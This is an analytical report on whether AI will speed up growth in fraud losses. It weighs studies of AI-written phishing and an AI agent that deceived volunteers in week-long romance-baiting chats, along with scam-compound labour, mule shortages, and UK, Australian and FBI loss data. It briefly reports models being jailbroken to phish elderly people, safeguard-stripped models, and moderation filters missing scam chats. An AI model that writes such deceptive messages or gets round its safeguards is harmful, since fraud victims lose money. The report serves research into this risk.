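Early AI-written phishing emails were less effective than good human ones. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested emails on 112 people. Generic phishing emails got 19% to 28% of recipients to click, emails written by GPT-4 got 30% to 44%, and emails that people wrote using a set of rules for seeming credible and relevant got 69% to 79%.

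A year later, AI phishing emails drew as many clicks as those written by human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly at universities, to four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct. The researchers judged that 71% of the AI emails needed no changes, up from 25% the year before. Researching and writing such an email by hand took them about 34 minutes per recipient, while the AI models did it for roughly four cents in fees.

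These results support the claim that the tool improves quickly, but less firmly than the headline figures suggest. Each group had about 25 people, and the standard errors on the three high click rates are around 12 percentage points. The human emails also did worse in 2024 than in 2023, which explains part of the narrowing gap. The AI had the advantage of tailoring each message to its recipient, while the experts sent one email to their whole group. Real offenders could also tailor their messages by using cheap labour.

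Heiding and colleagues estimated profits in 2024 with a formula much like the one above. They assumed that each successful phish brought in $136. They used the median conversion rate of legitimate online marketing, 2.35%, because they found no credible figure for how often a click leads to a payment. Valuing the offender's time at Russian wages, they estimated that emails written by human experts would lose $2.00 an hour and fully automated emails would earn about $95 an hour. The offender would need about 10,200 targets to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building the tool.

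These profits depend heavily on the borrowed rate. On the study's figures, an AI email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of the offender's time, so the emails would lose money if fewer than about one click in 500 led to a payment (0.14 ÷ (0.54 × 136) = 0.19%). The researchers did not measure what happened after the click, and they warned that their profit estimates were probably too high because they left out the labour of turning a click into money.

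Later tests give lower or less direct results. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a human writer would have done better or worse. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them cautious. One who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

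The gap between 54% and 11% is weak evidence about age, because the two studies used different emails and recruited participants differently. The content of an email can matter as much as who or what wrote it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an earlier field experiment that sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration. A test that compares one AI email with one human email may therefore mostly measure which email had the more convincing story.

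Two 2026 studies relied on participants' answers and did not count clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, participants found AI-written emails based on public social media data less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection, and the more personal an AI email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. *Engineered Persuasion* varied how much workplace detail the AI put into an email and asked participants what they would do. It describes earlier findings on AI's persuasiveness as mixed and notes that cheaper messages aren't necessarily convincing.

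### A week of conversation

The argument about labour concerns long conversations rather than single messages such as phishing emails. The most relevant experiment is therefore on "romance-baiting", in which an offender builds intimacy by text over weeks and then steers the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. Investment fraud of this general kind accounted for much of the recent growth in IC3 losses.

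In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues recruited volunteers through a university to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both strangers were human, but one was an AI agent built on two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both strangers followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

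Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) did what the AI asked and about four (18%) did what the human asked. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener.

This is the best evidence that AI can replace the people who do the talking, but the study is small and its human benchmark is weak. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so the apps may explain some of the difference. Installing a free app is also much easier to agree to than sending savings to a stranger.

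The researchers also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and many of those were victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made initial contact with victims and built their trust. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said that workers used ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish, translate and draft messages that a person then sent. Some operations were testing ways for one worker to use AI to answer several victims at once, but no insider reported a scam in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage.

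The insiders said the main reason was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than access to a commercial model. That undercuts the argument as it applies to the largest operations, at least at 2024 and 2025 prices, because their human conversations cost much less than the $40 in the example above. The objection is weaker for offenders without a captive workforce, because AI might give them labour nearly as cheap as a compound's. Model prices may also have fallen below the cost of forced labour since then, and police raids make a physical compound a liability.

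Insiders also said that senior staff take over once the victim trusts the scammer, because a mistake at that stage can waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling this final stage even as AI takes over the rest. If so, the number of skilled senior staff would limit how many victims an operation could handle, however many conversations its software could start.

### Video calls and agents

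These experiments all used text, but the best-known AI-enabled theft used video. In early 2024, Hong Kong police reported that a finance employee of a multinational company had transferred about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million) after a video call in which all the other participants, including the apparent chief financial officer and other colleagues, were fake. The British engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The loss was about 200 times the average for a BEC complaint to IC3 in 2025.

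The case shows that AI could raise the loss per victim as well as reduce the labour fraud requires. But a single theft can't show how fast this kind of fraud is growing, and this one became famous partly because it was unusual. A police officer on the case said he thought the offenders had prepared the footage in advance from public videos. A tool that could answer questions live would be more dangerous, since asking an unexpected question is an obvious way to check who is on the call.

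Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises banks on risk, expects such tools to become widely accessible within a few years, but thinks AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, will matter more. Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?*, estimate that once agents can run a scam from start to finish, the cost of running one could fall by 90% or more and successful scams could at least double.

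Their argument about timing relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. They say these models typically catch up with the leading ones within six to twelve months, and that versions without safeguards usually appear within days of release. A provider can ban an offender from its service but can't withdraw a model the offender has already downloaded. In June 2026 they wrote that models could not yet run such scams, but that models able to run one for days or weeks might arrive in one to two years.

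BCG published no method for either estimate, and it sells the kind of help it says banks need. The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with what insiders told Gressel and colleagues. Even if AI did all the chat for free, it would replace only 87% of the staff in the division they mapped. The remaining 13% included the managers and closers, who presumably cost more than trafficked workers, and an operation has costs besides staff. A 90% saving seems to require automating the final stage too, which insiders considered too risky.

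Doubling would also not necessarily be faster than the recent trend. BCG gave no date for it, and losses reported to IC3 already doubled between 2022 and 2025 without agents of this kind. Doubling in three years is growth of 26% a year, about the recent average. Growth would be faster only if the doubling took less time, such as two years (41% a year), or came on top of the existing trend. The expert panel's rapid-progress scenario, in which losses reach 2.4 times their 2025 level by 2028, is somewhat faster than doubling in three years.

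### Evidence that AI adds little so far

The strongest evidence against the fast view comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models for help with romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each test was a sequence of 12 questions that followed a fraud from planning to expansion. An automated grader scored the answers on a six-point scale that the researchers developed with police and policy experts.

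AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* scored 20,088 model answers for actionability. Of these, 88.5% scored one or two, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6% scored four or more, meaning an offender could use the material immediately. Among answers from models altered to remove their safeguards, 22.5% scored four or more. Newer and larger models did not consistently score higher, and the paper attributes the differences mainly to safety training.

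This is good evidence about AI as an adviser, and it counts against the idea that chatbots will soon turn large numbers of novices into competent fraudsters. But the evaluation did not test AI as a worker that talks to victims, and a scam compound that already has scripts and managers doesn't need advice. Safeguards that block advice may also do little to stop conversations with victims. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through popular moderation filters, which flagged none of them, because friendly chat looks harmless.

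The evaluation left out images, audio and video, and used only simple attempts to get round safeguards. Experts judged what a web search would have provided, but nobody ran the searches. The two altered models were fairly small, so the result is weak evidence of what a leading open-weight model would do without safeguards, which is the case BCG worries about.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, reaches a similarly restrained conclusion. Its AI section draws on 793 offenders whom Anthropic banned from its Claude models. The report concluded that AI is mostly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect" (quoted in Munera, 2026, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches, the same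 share as the year before, so there is no sign of a surge in successful deception, although a constant share could hide growth in the number of breaches.

The banned offenders were mainly hackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a slightly larger set of 832 accounts from the same source, 69% of which used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools. Phishing became 8.6% less common between the first and second halves of the year. But the researchers selected accounts whose activity they could match to a catalogue of hacking techniques, so a romance scammer who asked for help with affectionate messages would probably not appear. Anyone who used an open-weight model on their own computer would not appear either.

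Verizon's conclusion is also compatible with rapid growth in fraud. Offenders were sending false invoices and faking romances long before AI, and a tool that only lets them do more of this could still raise losses a great deal. Defenders may know how to detect a familiar hacking technique on a company network, but a lonely person chatting on a private phone has no security team. Verizon's data suggest that offenders are moving towards phones. According to Munera, the median click rate in simulated attacks was 40% higher for voice and text message lures than for email, which most of the human experiments tested.

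## The case that growth will slow or shift

After persuading a victim, an offender still has to collect the money and keep it. Forecasters who expect growth to slow think this step, called cash-out, limits most frauds. They think offenders can already persuade more people than they can collect from, so chatbots that persuade still more will add little fraud. They also note that banks, phone companies and governments have sharply cut some frauds, and that offenders then moved to others. When chip cards arrived, for example, offenders moved from copying cards to making fraudulent purchases online.

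### Stolen passwords and scarce mules

In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued that it is hard for a thief with a stolen password to send money out of an account irreversibly and without trace. Regulation E, a US consumer protection rule, limits a customer's liability for an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it. If anyone with a password could make irreversible, untraceable transfers, a dishonest customer could move her savings to an account she secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks offer the guarantee and stay in business, so such transfers must be hard for anyone to make, including a thief.

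Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and forward it, often believing they have a real job. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, describe a theft of $9,000. The thief sends the money from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 onwards. When the victim notices, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. Nobody can reverse the wire, so the mule ends up $8,100 in debt, the same amount the thief has gained.

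The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 money mules, reported that most handled a single transfer and were worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. Stolen passwords were plentiful by comparison. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 bank passwords, a rate of about 303,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, a gang would have needed about 303,000 mules a year to use them all. Banks also blocked or reversed $4.0 million of the $5.0 million that thieves took in five thefts Krebs documented from businesses and a charity.

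The prices of stolen bank logins suggest that accounts were hard to empty. Sellers offered logins for 5% of the balance or less, and a thief who could easily empty the account would have no reason to give up the other 95%. These were only asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of a completed sale. Phishers also preferred accounts that were easy to empty. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal, which let strangers pay each other and handled $12 billion of payments that year. But the four largest American investment firms, which together managed well over $4 trillion, drew less than 1% of attacks.

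Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small drop in the number of stolen passwords would not reduce fraud at all, because thieves could not use most of the ones they had. The same reasoning implies that a rise in stolen passwords, for example from better AI-written phishing, would not increase fraud much.

The claim covers only the bank accounts of American consumers, and it only partly carries over to authorised push payment (APP) fraud, where the victim sends the money. A bank that never promised a refund has less reason to try to recover the payment. But the offender still needs an account to receive the money and a way to empty it before a bank freezes it. In Britain, the receiving bank has shared the cost of refunds since October 2024, which gives it a direct reason to look for money mules among its own customers.

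### What cheaper persuasion buys

If AI makes it cheaper to persuade victims, losses need not rise in proportion. Suppose, hypothetically, that a gang spends $2,000 on persuasion and $3,000 on cashing out for each $10,000 theft. A budget of $1 million then pays for 200 thefts. If AI makes persuasion ten times cheaper, each theft costs $3,200 and the same budget pays for about 312, so losses rise by 56%. Even if persuasion were free, losses would rise by only 67%, because each theft would still cost $3,000 to cash out.

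If persuasion makes up a share s of the cost of a theft and becomes k times cheaper, losses on a fixed budget grow by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

| Persuasion's share of costs | Growth in losses if persuasion is ten times cheaper | Growth if persuasion is free |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2-fold | 1.25-fold |
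| 40% | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 80% | 3.6-fold | 5-fold |
| 95% | 6.9-fold | 20-fold |

A lot therefore depends on the share. In the scam division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of staff worked on contact and trust-building, which would put it near the bottom of the table. But that is a share of staff, so it leaves out whatever the operation paid to launder the money.

The formula assumes that a gang can buy as much cash-out as it wants at the same price. If mules are scarce, the gain is smaller. A gang with 100 mule accounts, each good for three transfers, can collect from 300 victims. If AI raises the number of people it persuades from 250 to 2,500, it can still collect from only 300, which is 20% more than before.

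But the gang can also pick the richest 300 of the 2,500. Florêncio and Herley expected thieves with more passwords than they could use to do the same and empty only the best accounts. A shortage of mules therefore limits the number of thefts more than the amount stolen. The recent growth in IC3's total somewhat resembles this pattern, because nearly all of it came from higher losses per complaint. However, the move towards investment fraud could have had the same effect without any shortage of mules.

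British figures for 2025 also fit the idea that the supply of mule accounts limits fraud losses. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, counted 62% more scam attempts and 16% more reported mule activity at nine British financial institutions, according to its foreword to UK Finance's annual report. UK Finance's members recorded 7% more authorised push payment (APP) cases and 19% higher APP losses. Losses therefore grew at about the pace of mule activity and much more slowly than attempts. One year of data from two different groups of banks can't establish a cause, and losses would also grow more slowly than attempts if banks stopped a larger share of them.

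### AI on both sides

Offenders seem to have adopted AI quickly but not very deeply. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described daily use of ChatGPT, but mostly as a writing aid, so wide adoption does not necessarily make offenders much more capable.

The use of AI that could most weaken the case for slow growth is opening bank accounts. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud detection, report that criminals use deepfakes when they open accounts and feed fake selfies into identity checks. They give no figures for how often this happens or succeeds. Florêncio and Herley thought thieves would struggle to open accounts in false names because American banks asked new customers to bring identity documents to a branch. Many banks now let customers open accounts online. If criminals can reliably use AI to pass these banks' checks, they can open accounts themselves instead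 of relying on mules, which would ease the shortage of accounts that the case for slow growth depends on.

Defenders also use AI. Commonwealth Bank of Australia uses thousands of conversational bots to answer scammers and draws on those conversations to improve its fraud detection, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). TPG Telecom, an Australian phone company, is testing bots from the same supplier, which have kept scammers talking for a total of seven months. That is about 5,100 hours, which a scam division of 300 people would work in roughly two days, so at this scale the bots waste very little of scammers' time. They may be more useful for gathering intelligence, such as the account number where a scammer wants the money sent.

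Other tools act earlier in a scam, before the payment. Google has introduced AI that warns Australians during phone calls that are probably scams. When UK Finance and a large online platform tested whether shared intelligence could improve ad screening, detection of fraudulent ads rose by 30%. Neither example shows how much money the tools saved.

### Australia after 2022

Losses have not grown everywhere as fast as in the FBI's figures. Nasdaq Verafin estimates that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025, and that these losses had grown 9.2% a year since 2023. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) grew 29% a year over the same period, from $12.5 billion to $20.877 billion. The global figure is a vendor's estimate, so national records are a better test.

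Australia is the clearest case of a fall. The National Anti-Scam Centre, a government body that opened in July 2023, combines reports to its Scamwatch service with data from police, banks, the securities regulator and a victim-support charity, and removes the duplicates it can find. The changes below are calculated from the rounded totals, except the last, which is the centre's own figure.

| Year | Reported scam losses | Change |
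|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A$1.8 billion | |
| 2022 | A$3.1 billion | +72% |
| 2023 | A$2.7 billion | −13% |
| 2024 | A$2.03 billion | −25% |
| 2025 | A$2.18 billion | +8% |

Australian fraud losses in 2025 were 29.7% below their 2022 peak of A$3.1 billion, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud* (2026) by the ACCC, the competition regulator that runs the National Anti-Scam Centre. Over the same three years, the US total recorded by IC3 doubled from US$10.3 billion to US$20.877 billion. Had Australian losses grown at the same rate, they would have reached about A$6.3 billion in 2025, nearly three times the actual figure. Offenders can use the same chatbots, in the same language, against Australians as against Americans, so the tools alone can't explain the American growth.

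The reason losses fell is less clear. They peaked the year before the centre opened, so part of the 2023 fall may have begun without it. Parliament passed a law in February 2025 that will impose duties on banks, phone companies and online platforms, but by March 2026 the government had not applied it to any of them. Consumer Action, a consumer advocacy group, highlighted the rise in 2025, saying in *Wrong direction* (2026) that losses were "headed in the wrong direction".

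The exchange that supplies the banks' data has also stopped disclosing which banks contribute, so the centre can no longer tell a change in fraud from a change in membership. This affects the 2025 rise more than the earlier fall. Losses to the five costliest scam types in 2025 fell by 9%, from A$1,445 million to A$1,312 million, while losses in the "other" category rose by 50% to A$872 million. The exchange's data accounted for about half of the "other" losses. Offenders may have moved to new scams, or banks may have classified the same scams differently.

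A survey supports the view that fraud itself declined. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, which asks people about scams whether or not they reported them, estimated that 596,600 Australians experienced one in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 (12%) fewer than the year before. About half of that fall came from phishing, and the estimate doesn't measure how much money people lost. Losses reported to Scamwatch in the first quarter of 2026 were 17% lower than a year earlier, but the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026) warns against drawing strong conclusions from one quarter.

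Offenders who gave up on Australians may have turned to people in other countries. If so, the world's losses did not fall, but the effect elsewhere must have been modest. Australian losses in 2025 were A$0.9 billion (less than US$1 billion) below their peak. IC3's total rose by $10.6 billion in the same years, so even if the entire Australian reduction had moved to the United States, it would explain less than a tenth of the American increase.

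### Britain after mandatory refunds

British figures are less reassuring. UK Finance splits authorised push payment (APP) fraud into redirection scams and payee scams. In redirection scams, which include invoice fraud and the impersonation of banks, police or chief executives, the victim means to pay a genuine recipient but the offender diverts the payment. In payee scams, which include purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams, the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be a fraudster.

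| Year | All APP losses | Redirection scams | Payee scams | Sent abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £420.7m | £220.3m | £200.5m | £22.7m |
| 2021 | £583.2m | £284.2m | £298.8m | £28.3m |
| 2022 | £485.2m | £240.5m | £244.6m | £24.7m |
| 2023 | £459.7m | £198.1m | £261.5m | £25.9m |
| 2024 | £484.0m | £160.1m | £323.9m | £49.9m |
| 2025 | £576.4m | £139.3m | £437.2m | £69.6m |

Redirection losses halved between 2021 and 2025. British banks now check whether the name a customer types matches the account, which can expose a diverted payment but doesn't help when the victim has the fraudster's real account name. Losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell by 60%, from £137.3 million to £55.5 million. Voice cloning and fluent chatbots ought to have helped these impostors more than almost any other fraudsters, so the fall is good evidence that defenders can reduce a type of fraud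 even as the tools for committing it improve. However, losses to payee scams grew enough to cancel nearly all of these reductions.

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Frontier Economics, the consultancy hired to evaluate the rule, found in *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* that losses sent over Faster Payments, the system that carries most British bank transfers, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. UK Finance's members, however, recorded a 20% rise in APP losses over Faster Payments, from £384.2 million in 2024 to £460.9 million in 2025.

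According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, much of the contradiction between the evaluators' figures and UK Finance's comes from differences in dates and scope. The evaluators dated each loss to the day the victim paid, while UK Finance uses the day the bank closed the claim, which can be much later. The evaluators' method is better for a before-and-after comparison, but it can miss recent scams that victims haven't noticed yet.

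The refund rule also covers much less fraud than UK Finance counts. It excludes payments abroad, payments by larger firms, and claims made more than 13 months after the payment, and it normally caps refunds at £85,000. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reported that victims got back £316 million, or 88% of losses within the rule, in the rule's first 18 months. Losses within the rule were therefore about £359 million (316 ÷ 0.88), or £239 million a year, less than half of the £576.4 million that UK Finance recorded for 2025.

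Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) acknowledges that some fraud may have moved outside the rule. Losses through payments sent abroad rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025, which could reflect such a shift. But they had already nearly doubled in 2024, when the rule applied for less than three months, so offenders must have had other reasons for preferring foreign accounts.

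Revised figures also contradict the early evidence that cases were falling. UK Finance first reported a 20% drop in APP cases for 2024, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025). The revised series UK Finance published a year later shows almost no change, with 231,474 cases in 2024 and 232,427 in 2023.

Losses have since accelerated. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports APP losses of £316 million for the first half of 2026, up 22% from a year earlier, and a 25% rise in cases. If losses in the second half match the first, the year's total will be £632 million, the highest in the series. Old scams discovered late could explain some of the increase, but their share should shrink the longer the refund rule is in force.

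### When cash-out gets easier

Those who expect faster growth reply that offenders can now bypass the banking system Florêncio and Herley described. In 2010, sending money irreversibly usually meant turning up in person or confirming by phone. When a victim buys cryptocurrency and sends it to the offender, the offender needs no mule and no bank can reverse the transfer. Cryptocurrency accounted for A$121.3 million of the A$334.8 million in losses reported to Scamwatch in 2025, the most of any payment method and just ahead of bank transfers.

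The bottleneck calculation works in their favour. Suppose cryptocurrency cuts the cost of cash-out to $1,000 for the gang that spends $2,000 on persuasion and $3,000 on cash-out for each theft.

| | Cost per theft | Thefts for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | $5,000 | 200 |
| AI only | $3,200 | 312 |
| Cryptocurrency only | $3,000 | 333 |
| Both | $1,200 | 833 |

Either change alone raises thefts by 56% to 67%, but together they more than quadruple them, because each removes the cost that limits the other's effect. Two forecasters who agree completely about AI can still reach very different forecasts if one thinks cash-out will stay expensive and the other thinks it has already become cheap.

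Governments can also make cryptocurrency harder to use. Australia had about 20 cryptocurrency cash machines in 2019 and has more than 2,000 now. Its financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, investigated the heaviest users with police and estimated that 85% were acting under pressure from scammers or as mules. In Tasmania, all of the top 15 users were victims. AUSTRAC capped cash deposits and withdrawals at A$5,000 and required scam warnings. The cap slows payments through the machines, but victims can still buy cryptocurrency online.

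The other reply is that national successes may be temporary. British APP losses fell by 21% between 2021 and 2023 but had returned nearly to their 2021 level by 2025. Australian losses fell for two years before they rose again. This is a fair objection to a forecast of lasting decline but a weaker one to a forecast of slower growth, because losses in both countries were still below their earlier peaks in 2025, while IC3's total had tripled since 2021. However, the British growth rate of 22% in early 2026 is not far below the 26% that IC3 recorded for 2025.

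## Business email compromise: how long fast growth lasted

Business email compromise (BEC) is a better test of how long a single fraud keeps growing at its early rate than national totals, which combine dozens of frauds, some growing and some shrinking. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has published annual figures for BEC since 2014, which makes its growth possible to track. BEC losses grew by 59% a year between 2015 and 2019, but by less than 4% a year between 2022 and 2025.

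IC3 received its first complaints of this kind in 2010. According to the FBI's *2015 Internet Crime Report*, the victims were American firms with long-standing suppliers in Asia, and offenders used imitation emails, intercepted faxes or phone calls to redirect invoice payments. In 2013 offenders began hacking or imitating the email accounts of chief executives and finance chiefs and requesting payments in their names. The FBI's *Scam Alerts* (2014) noted that the "man-in-the-email scam" was now called business email compromise.

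### The loss series

Most figures below come from the FBI's annual reports, including the three-year comparisons in its *2022 Internet Crime Report* and its 2025 report. A more exact loss for 2016 comes from the International Business Times, and one for 2019 comes from Sheridan (2020), *FBI: Business Email Compromise Cost Businesses $1.7B in 2019*. The 2017 figures come from *FBI: BEC Losses in 2017 Shot Up to Over US$675 Million* by Trend Micro, which sells email security software.

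| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Growth in losses | Losses per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,417 | $226 million | | $93,500 |
| 2015 | 8,119 | $275 million | | $33,900 |
| 2016 | 12,005 | $361 million | 31% | $30,000 |
| 2017 | 15,690 | $675 million | 87% | $43,000 |
| 2018 | 20,373 | $1,298 million | 92% | $63,700 |
| 2019 | 23,775 | $1,770 million | 36% | $74,400 |
| 2020 | 19,369 | $1,867 million | 5% | $96,400 |
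| 2021 | 19,954 | $2,396 million | 28% | $120,100 |
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2,742 million | 14% | $125,600 |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2,947 million | 7% | $137,100 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2,770 million | −6% | $129,200 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3,047 million | 10% | $123,000 |

The 2014 figure is a poor starting point because it conflicts with other FBI figures. The FBI's *2014 Internet Crime Report* gives losses of $226 million for the year, but its table for June to December shows only $60.3 million from 1,495 victims, or about $40,000 each. For both to be correct, the other 922 complaints would have to average about $180,000. The annual figure also exceeds the $215 million that the FBI reported in January 2015 for losses in 45 countries over the previous 14 months (Kerner, 2015, *Spam Campaign Business E-mail Compromise Pilfers $215 Million*).

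The 2015 row includes email account compromise, a small related category in which offenders target individuals and professionals such as lawyers. The FBI counted it separately from BEC that year but merged the two in later figures. The 2015 BEC losses are also uncertain, because the FBI report gives $263 million in its text and $246 million in its table of crime types.

The wave has three phases. The doubling times use the formula given earlier for constant growth.

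| Period | Losses at start and end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | $275 million to $1,770 million | 59% | 1.5 years |
| 2019 to 2022 | $1,770 million to $2,742 million | 16% | 4.7 years |
| 2022 to 2025 | $2,742 million to $3,047 million | 3.6% | 20 years |

BEC grew fast for about four years, counting from when IC3's figures became reasonably consistent, or about nine years, counting from the first complaints. A forecast for a new fraud could depend as much on the start date as on the growth rate.

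The number of complaints stopped growing about two years before the average loss per complaint did. Complaints nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019, then stayed between about 19,000 and 25,000 a year. The average loss quadrupled between 2016 and 2021 and has changed little since. From 2019 to 2021, total losses rose 16% a year even though IC3 received fewer complaints, because the average loss grew.

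A change in the type of BEC may explain part of this. The FBI's *2019 Internet Crime Report* describes a rise in payroll diversion, in which an offender poses as an employee and asks the payroll department to send the next salary to a new account. A month's pay is small by BEC standards. If these cases became less common in 2020, complaints would fall and the average loss would rise, as they did that year.

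### What a forecaster would have said in 2017

A forecaster who extended 2017's 87% growth rate would have predicted $0.675 billion × 1.87^8, or about $101 billion, for 2025.

| Year | Forecast at 87% a year | Recorded losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.26 billion | $1.30 billion |
| 2019 | $2.36 billion | $1.77 billion |
| 2020 | $4.41 billion | $1.87 billion |
| 2022 | $15.4 billion | $2.74 billion |
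| 2025 | $101 billion | $3.05 billion |

The forecast for 2025 is 33 times too high, and nearly five times the total losses from all crimes reported to IC3 that year. But the 2018 total was within 3% of the forecast for that year, so a forecaster who checked the method after one year would have become more confident in it just before it failed.

Averaging growth over more years makes the forecasts more accurate, but they are still too high. Losses grew by 57% a year from 2015 to 2017, and extending that rate gives $24.5 billion for 2025, eight times the recorded figure. A forecaster in 2022 who used the 16% annual growth of the previous three years would still have predicted $4.2 billion for 2025, which is 39% too high.

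A logistic curve seems like the obvious remedy. The table below shows logistic curves, each fitted to three equally spaced points, as with the IC3 totals.

| Points used | Implied ceiling | Year losses passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, 2016, 2017 | none | |
| 2016, 2017, 2018 | none | |
| 2017, 2018, 2019 | $2.1 billion | 2021 |
| 2015, 2018, 2021 | $2.7 billion | 2022 |
| 2016, 2019, 2022 | $2.9 billion | 2023 |
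| 2015, 2020, 2025 | $3.2 billion | |

A curve fitted only to the early years gives no ceiling because growth was still speeding up. The first ceiling appears when the 2019 figure is added. By then losses were already more than half of the $3.2 billion implied by the full series, so the curve could not have shown a ceiling while growth was at its fastest.

After that, the logistic forecasts were too low, but they missed by much less than extrapolation, which was too high. A forecaster who fitted the logistic curve in early 2020 to the previous three years would have expected losses to stay below $2.1 billion, about a third less than the 2025 figure. Extending the latest growth rate of 36% to 2025 would have given about $11 billion, nearly four times the actual figure.

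The full-series curve fits the history fairly well, staying within 25% of recorded losses in every year from 2015. It starts with growth of about 72% a year and reaches half its $3.2 billion ceiling in mid-2019. The good fit doesn't make that ceiling a reliable limit. Losses passed each of the three earlier ceilings within two years of the last data point used to calculate it, and another 10% rise like the one in 2025 would take them past this one too.

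### Annual losses and "exposed" losses

The FBI has at times also published much larger figures for BEC, called "exposed losses". These are worldwide running totals that start in October 2013 and include money that offenders tried to steal but didn't get. According to Trend Micro's account of the 2018 figure, the FBI drew on several sources, including police forces abroad. The annual figures count only losses reported in complaints to IC3 during one year.

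| Running total from October 2013 to | Worldwide total | IC3's annual figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | $3.1 billion | $275 million (2015) |
| December 2016 | $5.3 billion | $361 million (2016) |
| May 2018 | $12.5 billion | $675 million (2017) |

eWeek dated the $5.3 billion total to June 2016. December is more likely, because the FBI said its $12.5 billion total was 136% higher than in December 2016, and 12.5 ÷ 2.36 is 5.3.

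A running total of losses can never fall, and it can grow very quickly early on. *Email Scams Costing Businesses $3.1 Billion* (Weaver, 2016) reported a 1,300% increase "over 2015". That percentage matches the rise in the running total from $215 million in December 2014 to $3.1 billion in May 2016 ((3.1 ÷ 0.215) − 1 = 1,342%), but annual losses rose by 31% between 2015 and 2016. Some of the increase in the running total may also come from the FBI adding new sources rather than from any change in offending.

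Trend Micro predicted that BEC would cause "total global losses of over $9 billion" in 2018. The company probably meant the running total of losses. That total rose by $2.2 billion in the last seven months of 2016, a pace of $3.8 billion a year, and one more year at that pace would have taken it from $5.3 billion to about $9 billion. If the prediction was for 2018 alone, it was about seven times what IC3 recorded that year.

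In July 2018, the FBI published a total of $12.5 billion in losses. The company reported the figure under the headline *FBI Report: Global BEC Losses Exceeded US$12 Billion in 2018* and said it beat the prediction by more than $3 billion. But the total covered the four years and eight months ending in May 2018.

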